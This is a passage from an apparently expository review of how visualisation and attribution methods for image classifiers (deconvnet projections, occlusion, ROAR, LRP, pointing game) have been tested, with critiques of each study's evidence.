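Zeiler and Fergus also used pictures to look for faults in the network of Krizhevsky and colleagues. Its first-layer filters responded mostly to very fine or very coarse patterns and little in between. The second-layer projections contained aliasing artefacts, false patterns that appear when a grid samples an image too sparsely. Zeiler and Fergus attributed these to the first layer's stride of four pixels, the distance a filter moves between positions. On stripes that repeat every four pixels, a filter with this stride gives the same output at every step, so the next layer receives the same signal as it would from a plain surface.

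They reduced the first-layer filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and the stride from four to two. The new features were more distinctive, and fewer of them were "dead". The network also made fewer errors on the validation set:

| Single network | First guess wrong | Correct label not in five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Krizhevsky and colleagues, as published | 40.7% | 18.2% |
| Replication by Zeiler and Fergus | 40.5% | 18.1% |
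| Revised network | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| Revised network with more maps in layers 3 to 5 | 37.5% | 16.0% |

The revised network is the most practical result of the visualisation work, but it is weak evidence that the projections were useful. The missing middle frequencies were visible in the first-layer filters, which can be viewed without a deconvnet, so only the diagnosis of aliasing needed projections. The revised network also had full connections in layers three to five, where the 2012 network had sparse ones because it was split between two graphics processors. The published results do not separate the effect of this change from that of the new filters and stride. Widening the middle layers brought a further gain, but that change came from experiments with layer sizes, not from a visualisation.

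Some of the artefacts could also have come from the backward pass. It places 11-pixel-wide filters four pixels apart, so three filters overlap on most pixels in a row but only two on every fourth. This can leave a grid in the picture even if the features are sound. Flawed pictures could therefore have led to the same successful redesign, so the lower error rate does not show whether the pictures were faithful.

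### Nine photographs out of 50,000

Nine photographs are 0.018% of the validation set, and all nine come from the top of the map's activation range. How much this matters depends on what the map does for the remaining photographs. Oikarinen and Weng measured this in ResNet-50, a residual network (*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, 2024). They set one feature map at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss (the error measure used in training) changed on each validation photograph. On average, the 15 photographs that activated a map most strongly accounted for 0.26% of its total effect. The top tenth accounted for 31% and the top half for 77%.

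The strongest activations are still more important than ordinary ones, since each of the top 15 photographs contributed nearly nine times as much as an average photograph. But there are too few of them to account for much of the total.

Weaker activations would matter less if they came from weaker versions of the same pattern. This is roughly true of one of Oikarinen and Weng's examples, a map that responds to birds throughout its range, though to different kinds at different strengths. Another map responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals, so a display of its top nine images would presumably show only winter sports.

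*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) suggests that the second kind of map is more common. Its method divides a unit's activations into five ranges and finds labels for each. About 85% of units responded to unrelated concepts in different ranges, while about 15% responded to related concepts throughout, though a single unrelated range was enough to put a unit in the larger group. The lowest range deserves less attention, since activations near zero in ReLU layers matched no particular concept 93% of the time.

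Using a synthetic dataset, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) found in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* that intermediate activations of output units revealed associations in the layer below that the strongest activations did not. They propose using these intermediate activations to find confounding concepts, such as a background that happens to accompany a class.

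### Recent tests of descriptions based on top images

Work from 2025 has mostly examined verbal descriptions of units rather than projections, but many of these descriptions start from the same selection of top images. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compares the measures used to score such descriptions and applies two sanity checks to them. Scoring a description only on highly activating inputs fails, because it measures only recall. For the grass map, high recall means that strong activations occur where there is grass. It does not show whether grass usually produces a strong activation, and a vaguer description such as "outdoors" would fit the nine patches just as well.

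To avoid this problem, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimated how well descriptions matched activations over the whole validation set. Paid raters marked which photographs contained the described concept, and the researchers correlated these marks with the unit's activations. They compared five automatic methods on 100 units from ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer. One method, which fits its descriptions to the entire range of activations, reached an average correlation of 0.19. The other four, two of which use large language models to write detailed descriptions, ranged from 0.12 to 0.16.

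Oikarinen and colleagues think the language-model methods performed worse partly because they focus on highly activating inputs and become too specific. This is plausible, but the five methods also differ in other ways. Even the best correlation is low, though rater errors, estimated at a rate of 13%, may have reduced it. Oikarinen and colleagues also expect top images to work better for the units of a sparse autoencoder, a model that re-expresses a layer's activity through many units with narrower meanings.

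One result supports the use of top images. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that descriptions based on five of a unit's twenty strongest samples predicted activations better than descriptions based on five random samples, scoring 0.160 against 0.140 for visual units and 0.240 against 0.149 for text units. But the test used five other samples from the same top twenty, so the advantage applies to the strong end of the range, where nobody disputes that top images are informative, and may not extend to the rest.

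### What lowers an activation

The images that activate a unit most strongly also contain as little as possible of whatever suppresses it. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, tested how much these images leave out. For each unit in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a patch, 48 pixels square, into a random corner of each. Some patches were random, and others came from the images that activated the unit least.

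| Average activation | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Random patch | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Patch from least activating images | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |

In the two convolutional networks, a random patch made little difference, so the pasted edges cannot account for most of the drop. The corner patch suppressed the units even though the pattern that excited them was presumably still visible in most cases. Hesse and colleagues also examined what the suppressing patches contained, and report that units are often suppressed by features of a class related to the one that excites them. In one example, features of Leonbergers suppress a unit that responds to features of border collies, another dog breed. The evidence that this contrast recurs across units is qualitative.

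Adding the least activating images to the nine-image display would correct the selection, but the deconvnet's rectification would still remove negative contributions from the pictures. Starting the backward pass from the unit's negative value before the ReLU might fix this, since it reverses the signs, as it did for output B in the worked example.

Research on animals has led to similar advice. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) uses a computer model of each visual neuron studied in monkeys to predict its response to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. It collects both the most and the least activating images because many of these neurons respond in a graded way to both ends of a scale. It argues that using only the most activating images would capture "only half of the encoding axis", meaning one of the two ends rather than a measured share of the neuron's behaviour.

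### Projections without a photograph

Projecting a unit back without an input image avoids the need to select images. He and Pugeault (2017) did this in *Deep saliency*, a study of networks that predict where people look in a photograph, by setting a single unit to a constant value. Without an image, there are no switches to guide the unpooling, so they copied each value to every position in its pooling region. The other steps were the same as in the deconvnet.

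He and Pugeault applied the procedure to VGG-19, a network trained on ImageNet, before and after training it further (fine-tuning it) to predict gaze. Fine-tuning barely changed the patterns from the first three pooling layers. In the deeper layers, variations on a centre surrounded by a contrasting ring replaced the original patterns. He and Pugeault connect this to an old theory in psychology that people look at places that differ from their surroundings.

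They also raised the constant from 0.5 to 3 and saw the pattern spread outwards like a wave, which they attribute to its higher energy. The procedure they describe cannot produce this effect, because copying, filtering and rectification all preserve proportions. Doubling the starting value doubles every pixel and leaves the shape unchanged. The apparent spread must come from something else, most likely the conversion of the numbers into an image, which can make faint outer values visible.

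As a check, He and Pugeault fed a projected pattern back into the network. The pattern activated the unit it came from, but it activated some other units in the same layer more strongly. They interpret this as redundancy, since many units had learned similar patterns. It also means the pattern does not show what distinguishes its unit from the others.

The study compares only two sets of learned weights, and it would need a control with random weights to show that the rings do not come from the procedure itself. When a single value spreads through many layers of small filters, far more paths lead to the central pixels than to the outer ones, and rectification keeps the positive contributions from cancelling. A bright centre might therefore appear with almost any weights. The original VGG-19 did not give the same patterns, so the weights matter to some extent, but fine-tuning may have changed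 something as simple as the balance of positive and negative weights.

A fair control would use several sets of random weights, with the same spread of values in each layer as the fine-tuned network. If rings appeared there too, they would not be evidence that the network had learned to detect contrast. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016), which generated textures with an untrained network, states the principle that if an untrained network gives a similar visualisation, the picture is evidence about the architecture and not about training. The nine-image display also lacks this control. Even the earliest pictures in Zeiler and Fergus's training series come from epoch 1, not from the untrained network.

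A random-weight control would still not show that the rings had anything to do with gaze. Showing that would require fine-tuning the network on the same photographs for a different task. He and his co-authors later made such a comparison, but with real images instead of projections.

*What Catches the Eye?* (He, Borji and colleagues, 2018) scored feature maps by how active they were at the points where people had looked. Most of the high-scoring maps focused on one kind of object or part, such as heads. *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (He, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2019) labelled the regions people had looked at in 700 photographs. In VGG-16, a similar network, the ten maps in the last convolutional layer that responded best to human heads had an average score of 1.21 before fine-tuning and up to 3.38 afterwards. For text, the score rose only from 1.10 to 1.38.

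The 2019 study also fine-tuned the network on the same images for scene classification, and concluded that most of the change in its features came from the task rather than the new photographs. It also tested gaze prediction on 80 artificial displays in which one item stands out, for example by its colour or orientation. Deep networks did worse on these than older hand-built models. This fits poorly with the 2017 interpretation, since a network whose deeper layers had mainly learned to detect contrast between centre and surround might be expected to do well on such displays.

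## Tests that cover parts of the image or compare with marked objects

If a projection shows the pattern that caused an activation, hiding that pattern should lower the activation. Zeiler and Fergus tested this by sliding a grey square over a photograph and running the network again at each position, a procedure they called occlusion sensitivity. Each time, they recorded the probability of the correct class, the label the network ranked first, and the total activity of the layer-five feature map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

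Occlusion measures the effect of a large change to the image, whereas a gradient map shows only the effect of slight ones. Occlusion also needs no rule for sending signals backwards through a ReLU. However, it is slower, because moving the square eight pixels at a time over a 224-by-224-pixel photograph takes up to 784 forward passes, while a gradient takes a single backward pass. The resulting map also cannot show detail much finer than the square.

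| Correct label | Strongest layer-five map responded to | Covering this lowered the correct class's probability most | Some labels that ranked first at other positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | the dog's face | the dog's face | tennis ball, keeshond, Pekinese |
| Car wheel | text on the car | the wheel | racer, cab, police van |
| Afghan hound | faces | the dog | Irish setter, mortarboard, academic gown |

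In the Pomeranian photograph, the projection showed the dog's face, and the classifier's output depended on the same area. When the square covered the face but left the dog's ball visible, the network's top prediction changed to "tennis ball".

The car photograph is more instructive because the projection highlighted a different part of the image from the one that most affected the output. Cabs, police vans and racing cars often carry lettering, so the text may even have raised the scores of rival labels, though Zeiler and Fergus did not test this. A researcher who explains a decision using the feature map with the strongest response has not measured how much the decision depends on that map.

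### What the drop in activity validates

When the square covered the region shown in the projection, the feature map's activity fell sharply. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the projection corresponds to the structure that stimulates the map, "hence validating the other visualizations". Tests on three photographs are not enough to validate the others. All three tests used the strongest map of layer five, while the other visualisations cover layers two to five and include maps chosen at random.

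The architecture also guarantees part of the result, because a square outside a unit's receptive field cannot change its activation, and the projection is zero there as well. But the architecture does not determine where inside the receptive field a square will lower the activation, so the drop at the dog's face is evidence that the projection had the right location.

Covering the dog's face with a square is much weaker evidence about the pattern, because the square hides everything beneath it and a plain crop of the face would have passed the same test. To test whether the projection does better than a crop, one could cover only the projection's brightest pixels and compare the drop with the drop from covering equally many other pixels in the same patch.

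### Objects and their surroundings

Zeiler and Fergus also wanted to know whether the network locates the object or merely uses its surroundings. In the 2014 version, they concluded that the network is highly sensitive to local structure and "is not just using broad scene context". The three photographs support this claim as worded, since covering a small region around the object was enough to lower the probability of the correct class.

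Occlusion maps don't show that context is unimportant. A small square leaves most of the background visible, and backgrounds tend to be repetitive. Suppose a score depends only on the stronger of two pieces of evidence, grass on the left and grass on the right. If they are equally strong, covering either side alone changes nothing, although covering both would lower the score. An occlusion map would then mark all the grass as irrelevant. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, mention earlier findings that classifiers failed to recognise a cow on a beach and labelled an empty hilly landscape "herd of sheep". Place labels such as "bedroom" describe the surroundings themselves, so studies of scene classifiers remove several regions in turn.

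### The same part in five dogs

The 2013 text includes another covering experiment, which is not in the 2014 conference version. Zeiler and Fergus tested whether the network represents a facial feature, such as the left eye, as the same part in different photographs, although nobody had designed it to. They randomly chose five frontal photographs of dogs and masked the same part of the face in each.

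For photograph i, let xᵢ be the features of a layer before masking and x̃ᵢ the features afterwards. The change is εᵢ = xᵢ − x̃ᵢ. Zeiler and Fergus kept only the signs of these changes and compared them between photographs:

Δ = Σ H(sign(εᵢ), sign(εⱼ)), summed over all pairs i ≠ j

H is the Hamming distance, which counts the entries where two lists differ. A low value means that masking the part changed the features in a consistent way. The published scores are averages:

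| Masked part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer five, the eyes score clearly lower than random parts, and the nose somewhat lower. Zeiler and Fergus took this as a sign that the layer establishes some correspondence between parts. The difference nearly disappears in layer seven, and they suggested this may be because the upper layers distinguish between breeds.

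The experiment did not rule out a simpler explanation. In frontal photographs of dogs, the left eye tends to be in about the same place in the frame. Layer five still has a grid of positions, so masking the same place in two photographs changes many of the same units, whatever the place contains. If the random masks fell in different places, their scores would be higher for that reason alone. Layer seven has no grid, and the advantage over random masks almost disappears there, which fits this explanation just as well. Masking one arbitrary position in all five photographs would have distinguished the two explanations. Either way, the experiment concerns the network's features and does not test the projections.

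### Covered photographs are unlike the training data

Covering part of a photograph with a grey square may change a classifier's output because the classifier was not trained on such images, and not because the square removed something informative. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs treated the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there, but the original network could not use it.

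This objection is weaker for the three photographs above than for tests that delete most of an image. A square over the background made the photograph as unlike the network's training images as a square over the Pomeranian's face did, but had a much smaller effect. Unfamiliarity alone therefore cannot explain why the drops varied with the square's position, though it may have made them larger.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called remove and retrain, or ROAR:

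1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test photograph by importance.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training set and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
4. Compare the loss of accuracy with the loss after removing random pixels.

The more accuracy falls when the top-ranked features are removed, the better the ranking. They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even though only useless features had been removed, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features had been removed and the informative ones started to go.

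Hooker and colleagues then tested plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph. They also tested versions that square these maps or combine maps from noisy copies of the photograph. They did not test the deconvnet, and they warn against assuming that the result for guided backpropagation holds for similar methods. On ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs, the three basic methods did worse than random removal at every level, and no better than a Sobel filter, which marks edges without using the network. Two of the methods that combine maps, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random removal.

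In a separate test on CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that removing pixels ranked by guided backpropagation did not lower accuracy until 70% of them were gone.

These results are weaker evidence against guided backpropagation than they appear, because retraining tests whether a new network can learn the labels from the remaining pixels, while the explanation was about the old network. If the same information is present in two places and the old network used only one, a correct explanation marks that one. After it is removed, the new network can still learn from the other. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and say that a fall in accuracy is easier to interpret than no fall.

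The shape of the removed area matters too. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023, revised 2026) compared two ways of removing pixels from bird photographs that use no information about the network. A retrained network was 71% accurate after a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% accurate after a single random rectangle of the same area was removed. Removing a thin outline leaves the neighbouring pixels in place, and these still show most of what the outline contained.

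A blurred map removes something closer to a block, so blurring should improve its score. It cannot improve the explanation. If A is the map, X the photograph, Z the network together with the explanation method, and k any processing that uses only the map, then

I(Z; k(A) | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Processing a map cannot add information about the network that produced it. Yet Gaussian blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. In ROAD, a variant of ROAR intended to remove some of its confounds, blurring improved the score in 78 of 81. The CIFAR-10 study had already suspected such a bias, because smoothing the map of one of its methods raised that method's score.

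Song and colleagues did not test guided backpropagation or the deconvnet. But guided backpropagation produces sharp, thin lines, which may explain much of why it scores poorly on ROAR. ROAR is therefore weak evidence against guided backpropagation and provides no evidence about the deconvnet.

### Outlines drawn by people

Another kind of test compares the explanation with an object that people have marked, leaving the photograph and the network unchanged. Mahendran and Vedaldi used 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined foreground objects. They ran each reversed network from the class with the highest score and reduced the result to one value per pixel. They then passed this map to GrabCut, a program that starts from a rough guess and separates foreground from background.

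Their main measure was intersection over union. This is the area shared by the predicted and the marked object divided by the area that at least one of them covers, so a perfect match scores 100%. They also counted the pixels that the program correctly assigned to object or background. As a baseline, they gave GrabCut the same blurred blob for every photograph.

| Map given to GrabCut | Overlap, AlexNet | Correct pixels, AlexNet | Overlap, VGG-16 | Correct pixels, VGG-16 |
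|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 57.07% | 82.82% | 56.33% | 82.45% |
| Hybrid similar to guided backpropagation | 55.57% | 82.31% | 56.25% | 83.29% |
| Deconvnet | 48.26% | 75.85% | 48.16% | 76.52% |
| Fixed central blob (no network) | 46.27% | 78.97% | 46.27% | 78.97% |

The deconvnet did about as well as using the same blob for every photograph, with slightly better overlap and slightly fewer correct pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute this to the deconvnet's nearly uniform response when it starts from a class score. The gradient map and the hybrid, which reuse the forward ReLU masks, both bring out the foreground.

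GrabCut influences all these results. It greatly improved even the blob's result, and it seemed to work better with diffuse maps, because a map concentrated on outlines can leave holes in the middle of an object. That may be why the hybrid's pictures, though much sharper and more attractive to viewers, did not beat the gradient map.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, used a simpler test called the pointing game. A method is given the name of an object in the photograph and scores a hit if the brightest point of its map lies on an object of that kind. They tested three networks and used an improved variant of the deconvnet instead of the original.

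On the VOC07 collection, always pointing at the centre of the photograph scored 69.5%. The deconvnet variant scored between 73.1% and 75.5%, depending on the network, and the gradient between 76.0% and 79.3%. The gradient's lead was wider on photographs that contained small objects and at least one distracting category. On these, the centre scored 42.6%, the deconvnet variant 45.9% to 52.8%, and the gradient 56.8% to 61.4%. On COCO, a larger collection of more crowded photographs, the gradient scored higher with two networks, and the deconvnet variant scored slightly higher with the third.

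The deconvnet seems to do poorly partly because much of its map is not specific to the class. Zhang and colleagues made a second map with the signs of the class's weights reversed, scaled both maps to the same total, and subtracted the second from the first. This cancels what the two maps have in common. On the difficult VOC07 photographs, it raised the deconvnet variant's score with GoogLeNet from 49.4% to 67.7%.

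### Why a poor match need not mean a poor explanation

People mark the object named by the label, but the network may have used something elsewhere in the image. If a network labels a photograph "sheep" because of the hillside, a faithful map highlights the hillside and scores badly. Even when the network uses the object, it may need only part of it, such as a dog's face, whereas the overlap measure rewards a map for covering the whole dog. Arras and colleagues make both points.

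A good match with the marked objects does not prove that a map is faithful either, as the central blob shows. The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. The contrastive form of Excitation Backprop, Zhang and colleagues' own method, had the best score in the pointing game for every network on both collections. But when the task was to draw a box around the main object in ImageNet photographs, it failed in 57.0% of cases, while the gradient and the deconvnet variant each failed in 41.6%.

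The deconvnet may have done poorly in the segmentation test because its map misrepresents what the network used, or because the network used more of the background than people expect. The gradient map comes from the same network and overlaps much better with the objects, which makes the second explanation less likely but does not rule it out. The segmentation test is hardly usable for scenes, because a scene such as a bedroom has no outline to mark within the photograph.

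### Artificial images with a known answer

One can avoid the ambiguity by building images in which only one part distinguishes the classes. *Visual Explanation by Interpretation* (Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars, 2017) introduced an8Flower, a dataset of synthetic flowers made this way. In the six-class version, the colour of one fixed part of the flower determines the class. In the twelve-class version, the class depends on both the colour and which part has it. A network that classifies these flowers accurately has to use the coloured part, so a mask of that part can serve as the correct answer.

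Oramas and colleagues' own method also addresses the problem of the car wheel. It fits a linear model that predicts each class from the responses of all the network's filters, with a limit on the total size of the weights so that only a few filters get nonzero weights. For a new photograph, it then projects the filters that contribute most to the predicted class, rather than the strongest feature map. The weights belong to the fitted model and not to the network, so they had to check whether the network uses the selected filters at all. When they set those filters to zero, the network lost more accuracy than when they removed filters at random.

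Oramas and colleagues also dealt with a grid-like texture that deconvnet-style projections often have in lower layers. They traced it to layers whose filters move more than one pixel at a time. This supports the earlier suspicion that some of the artefacts Zeiler and Fergus saw in the 2012 network came from the backward pass.

The remedy is to run the layer backwards with a stride of one, after enlarging the incoming signal to fit. For an input A pixels wide, a filter M wide, padding O and stride S, the forward output has a width of

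B = (A + 2O − M)/S + 1, rounded down

In Zeiler and Fergus's first layer, with A = 224, M = 7, S = 2 and one pixel of padding, B is 110. With a stride of one, B would be 220. The method therefore stretches the 110 by 110 signal to 220 by 220 by repeating each value, and then filters it. This removes the grid, but the result is no longer the exact backward pass through the network's weights. The change seems to do little harm. When Oramas and colleagues covered the regions marked as most relevant in each map, up to 30% of the image, the effect on the network's confidence differed by only 2% on average between this method and ordinary guided backpropagation.

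On the flowers, they measured the overlap with the mask at many brightness thresholds and report the area under the resulting curve, as a percentage:

| Method | Six classes | Twelve classes |
|---|---|---|
| Selected filters, resampled projection | 22.5 ± 0.82 | 23.2 ± 0.60 |
| Selected filters, guided backpropagation | 21.3 ± 0.77 | 21.9 ± 0.72 |
| Selected filters, enlarged activation map | 16.8 ± 2.63 | 16.1 ± 1.30 |
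| Grad-CAM | 17.5 ± 0.25 | 14.8 ± 0.16 |

Grad-CAM is a widely used method that weights the feature maps of a late layer by their gradients and enlarges the result. The projections did better than the coarse maps, and resampling added a little over one point, not much more than the variation between runs. The table does not separate the value of a projection as an explanation from the effect of filter selection, which benefits the first three rows but not Grad-CAM. Oramas and colleagues did not test the original deconvnet on the flowers.

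Arras and colleagues note that every an8Flower image contains a single flower and that all the flowers are the same size. They wanted a more varied test with known answers, so they used computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface, and a network trained to answer questions about them, such as what colour a particular object is. The question determines which object matters, and the background contains no information. They compared ten explanation methods, and some of their conclusions contradict earlier comparisons. Their measures require only that most of a map's total value lies on the relevant object, so leaving part of the object unmarked does not lower the map's score.

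A poor match is much clearer evidence against an explanation in this setting than in ordinary photographs, although the network may have used some of the other objects to find the right one.

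## Explaining what a scene classifier relies on

To explain why a network labelled a photograph "bedroom", a researcher must find out which units were active, what in the photograph activated them, and whether the "bedroom" score depended on them. A projection gives evidence only about what activated a unit. The most active unit may not be one the label depends on, as in Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of the car wheel.

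### Ranking, projecting and disabling units

A fuller explanation puts the projection between two other steps:

1. Rank the units of a layer by how much each contributes to the "bedroom" score.
2. Project the leading units back to pixels.
3. Disable those units by setting their activations to zero, run the photograph again, and record how far the score falls.

Units in layer seven can be ranked exactly by their contribution to a class score, because the score is a weighted sum of their activations. A unit with activation a and weight w contributes w·a, so a weakly active unit with a large weight can outrank the most active one. The ranking also depends on which alternative class the researcher is considering. To explain why the network classified a scene as "bedroom" rather than "hotel room", the researcher would rank units by (w_bedroom − w_hotel)·a. A unit that responds to beds may add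 equally to both scores, and so help distinguish both labels from "kitchen" but not from each other.

Units in layer five have no single weight for "bedroom", so a researcher has to estimate their contributions, for example by multiplying each activation by the gradient of the score with respect to it. This would be exact if the score changed linearly as the activation shrank to zero, but the ReLUs in the upper layers can make the change nonlinear. Setting each of the 256 feature maps to zero in turn is more direct and requires 256 runs of the upper layers. Both methods identify units that mattered to the score, but neither shows what those units respond to.

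The projection is evidence of where in the photograph a unit responded to a pattern and roughly what that pattern looked like. To justify the name "bed", as with "grass" earlier, we would also have to test the unit on other photographs.

Disabling the units shows whether this network's score for this photograph depended on them. The researcher needs to compare the drop in score with a baseline, such as the drop after disabling the same number of equally active but low-ranked units. A small drop is ambiguous, because another unit may provide the same information. Even a large drop doesn't show that the score depended on the bed. To test that, the researcher has to remove the bed from the photograph and see whether the units' activations and the score both drop.

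Oramas and colleagues followed much the same sequence, using a fitted linear model to select the filters. The main studies of scene classifiers each cover only part of this sequence.

### Removing the regions that a heatmap ranks highest

The backward pass can start at the class score instead of an individual unit, and the result can be treated as a heatmap of the photograph. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) tested such heatmaps on scenes and objects, comparing the deconvnet, the gradient map and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

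LRP divides the class score among the units of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this down to the pixels. In its simplest form, the share R of lower unit i is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

where a is an activation, wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit i to unit j in the layer above, and Rⱼ is what unit j received. The pixel values should therefore add up to the score, although practical versions add a small term to keep the denominator away from zero. In the seven-pixel example worked through earlier, this rule gives (0, 4, −3, 0, 0, 0, 0) for output A and (0, 2, −4, 0, 0, 0, 0) for output B. These add up to the two scores, 1 and −2, whereas the deconvnet gave both outputs the same picture at different brightness.

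To test a heatmap, Samek and colleagues divided the photograph into regions of 9 by 9 pixels. They replaced the region that the heatmap ranked highest with random pixel values, ran the network again, and continued down the ranking until they had replaced 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image. If the heatmap identifies what the score depends on, the score should fall quickly. They summarised the fall as the area over the perturbation curve:

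AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) · average of Σₖ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], with k running from 0 to L

Here f is the class score, x₀ the intact photograph, xₖ the photograph after k replacements and L the number of replacements. The average is over photographs, and a larger value means the class score falls faster. The baseline replaced regions in random order.

They used 5,040 photographs from each of three collections. One network, trained on Places, classified the photographs from Places and SUN397, and another classified those from ImageNet.

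| Photographs | LRP | Deconvnet | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | fastest fall | second | slower fall than random order |
| Places | fastest fall | second | faster than random order, at least at first |
| ImageNet | fastest fall | second | third |

Samek and colleagues suggest that the gradient map did badly on SUN397 because those photographs differ from the network's training images, so small changes to them are a poor guide to how the network behaves. They did not test this explanation separately.

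The methods beat random order by much less on both scene collections than on ImageNet. Samek and colleagues attribute this to cluttered scenes having evidence almost everywhere. If they are right, a heatmap with a few bright regions may be the wrong kind of explanation for many scenes. However, the comparison involves two different networks, and AOPC depends on the network as well as the heatmap. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, AOPC rose and fell with the network's accuracy during training.

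The deconvnet's second place may be compatible with the tests on marked objects, even though the gradient map usually did better in those. Samek and colleagues describe the gradient maps for scenes as close to random, and GrabCut, the segmentation program in Mahendran and Vedaldi's test, can tolerate a lot of scattered noise. Region removal is also the more relevant test for scenes because it shows what the score depends on.

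Even so, random order is easy to beat. A ranking that favoured edges and textured surfaces might also beat it, but Samek and colleagues did not include an edge filter, the control that Hooker and colleagues later used. Samek and colleagues computed heatmaps only for the label the network ranked first, so the test could not show whether a method gives different pictures for different classes. Because the test ranks whole 9-by-9 regions, it also does not measure the fine detail that makes projections attractive. The usual objection to removing pixels applies to the random patches as well.

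Some of the researchers who ran this comparison, including Sebastian Bach, had also devised LRP, the winning method. Samek and colleagues argue that region removal does not rely on the principle behind LRP. They also used other researchers' classifiers and took LRP's settings unchanged from earlier work. These safeguards are reasonable, but the way they combined the three colour channels may have favoured LRP. For LRP they summed the signed values, so evidence against the label ranked low. For the deconvnet and the gradient map they used the magnitude, which ranks strongly negative pixels as highly as strongly positive ones.

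They also counted LRP's smaller image files in its favour, as a sign of simpler heatmaps. For SUN397, the average JPEG file was 14 KB for LRP, 20 KB for the deconvnet and 25 KB for the gradient map. This is weak evidence of quality, because blurring any heatmap would shrink its file without making it more faithful.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) used the same test on GoogLeNet to compare LRP with gradient maps, but did not include the deconvnet. LRP again produced the faster fall. In a photograph labelled "volcano", the gradient map gave high values to the sky. The paper treats this as an error, although the network may have learned to use the sky.

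### How little of a bedroom is enough

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, started with photographs that an AlexNet trained on Places205 classified correctly. At each step they removed the segment whose loss least reduced the score for the correct scene, and they stopped when the network changed its answer. The remaining image contained roughly the minimum the network needed to give the right label.

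In one version of the test, the segments were objects that people had outlined in photographs from the SUN database. This allowed Zhou and colleagues to count how often each kind of object survived:

| Scene | Objects kept, with the share of minimal images |
|---|---|
| Bedroom | bed 87%, wall 28%, window 21% |
| Art gallery | paintings 81%, pictures 58% |
| Amusement park | carousel 75%, ride 64%, roller coaster 50% |
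| Bookstore | bookcase 96%, books 68%, shelves 67% |

Removing segments one after another can find evidence that the sliding grey square misses because it appears in two places. Once the procedure has removed one of two interchangeable pieces of evidence, the label depends on the other, so the procedure keeps it. But a minimal image shows what was enough for the label, which may not be what the score for the full photograph depended on. If the bed and the rest of the room were each enough, the minimal image might contain only the bed, even though removing the bed from the full photograph would not change the label.

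*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) measured how much newer systems can infer about a scene from a single object. It tested LLaVA and InternVL, which answer questions about images in words, unlike the convolutional classifiers discussed so far.

| Task | Image | LLaVA | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific scene | full scene | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Specific scene | one object, no background | 58.6% | 53.4% |
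| Broader category of scene | one object, no background | 93.8% | 85.0% |

One object was therefore usually enough for the models to identify the broad category, but often not the specific scene. Accuracy from one object also varied with the type of scene. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Zhou and colleagues, who chose which parts of each photograph to keep in order to preserve its label.

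### What the units of a scene network respond to

If beds matter so much to the label, we might expect some units to respond to them. Zhou and colleagues looked for such units with a method based on covering parts of the image. They preferred it to the deconvnet because it was simpler and easy to apply to any trained convolutional network. They did not report that the deconvnet's projections were misleading.

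They ran about 200,000 photographs, roughly half of objects and half of scenes, through the scene-trained network and through a network of the same design trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they selected the photographs that activated it most. They made about 5,000 copies of each photograph, each partly covered by a random patch of 11 by 11 pixels in a different position, and recorded how much the activation changed to map which positions mattered. They then centred the maps on the unit's location and averaged them to estimate the receptive field the unit actually uses.

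| Layer | Calculated width in pixels | Measured, scene network | Measured, object network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, after pooling | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| 2, after pooling | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| 3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
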